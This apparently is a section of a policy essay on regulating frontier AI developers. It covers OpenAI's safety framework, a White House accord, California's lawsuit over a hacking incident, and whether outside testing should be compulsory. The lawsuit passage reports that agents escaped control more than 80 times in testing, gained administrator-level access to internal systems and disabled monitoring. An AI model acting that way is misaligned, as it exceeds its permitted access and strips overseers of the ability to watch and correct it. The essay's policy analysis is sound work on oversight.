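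OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" outside input looks oddly weak beside the EU code, which normally requires outside evaluation of a new model. The longer European document could contain a firmer commitment, but it isn't public. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. That makes sense for a compliance document, and it is a reason not to treat the framework as a full account of the company's safety practices.

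### A voluntary accord and a lawsuit

The federal government has relied on persuasion. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

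The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI cited it seven weeks later when it announced its four embedded assessments, while the first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators before the accord existed, and none of the four assessments is a compliance audit.

The US government may ask for more. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the body commissioned a study of AI risks and asked one of its officials, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report incidents.

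California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, without waiting for new rules. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

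Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that this number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

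OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and continued to cooperate with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI protected its own tests adequately or described them honestly, which are the questions for the court. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported them.

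Both claims rest on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are much older than SB 53. One likely attraction is that the claims don't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework. The July test fell largely outside the framework's requirements, so a case based only on broken promises would have been harder to bring.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but the total could be far larger if the court counted every user who saw a misleading statement. The other remedies could be harsher. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring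 and secure test environments. A judge would then decide what counts as an adequate safeguard.

The suit could also make companies more reluctant to disclose mistakes voluntarily, unless the law penalizes them for not disclosing. Bonta cites as evidence OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

If the law required developers to admit outside testers, those testers would be in a stronger position to negotiate access and the right to publish. The requirement would also bind a company's competitors, which weakens the common argument that a careful developer would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

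The shortage of qualified evaluators is a serious problem for compulsory testing but a smaller one for compulsory audits. If six companies each released four major models a year, and each model needed an outside test in three risk areas, they would need 72 evaluations a year, many of them urgent, compared with six annual audits. Several developers already depend on the same specialist firm, Irregular. A guaranteed market would attract new evaluators, but this would take time, so Illinois was sensible to allow 18 months before the first audits.

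Security is harder to deal with, because each additional team that gets a model without its usual safeguards creates another place from which it could escape or be stolen. Carly Tryens of AVERI, as relayed by MINT Research, complains that laws demand secure audits but offer little guidance on how to conduct them. Secure enclaves might eventually help, but the August pilot covered only a small model. For now, it is safer to run the most dangerous tests on the developer's premises, but this gives the developer more control over what evaluators see.

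Existing laws do least to address the objection that audits will become box-ticking. Suppose a company promises in its framework to arrange outside tests "where appropriate", then decides that none are appropriate this year and records its reasons. An auditor who checks compliance would have to pass the company, although nobody outside it has tested anything. Even Anthropic's 2025 policy, which committed the company to outside reviews roughly once a year, limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

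A better law would require the auditor to assess whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion that a model is safe enough, and would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, as Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested. He cites financial auditing as a warning of what happens when auditors come to depend on the companies they check. Accountants have detailed standards for what accounts should contain, whereas an AI auditor would often have to judge a company against standards the company wrote itself.
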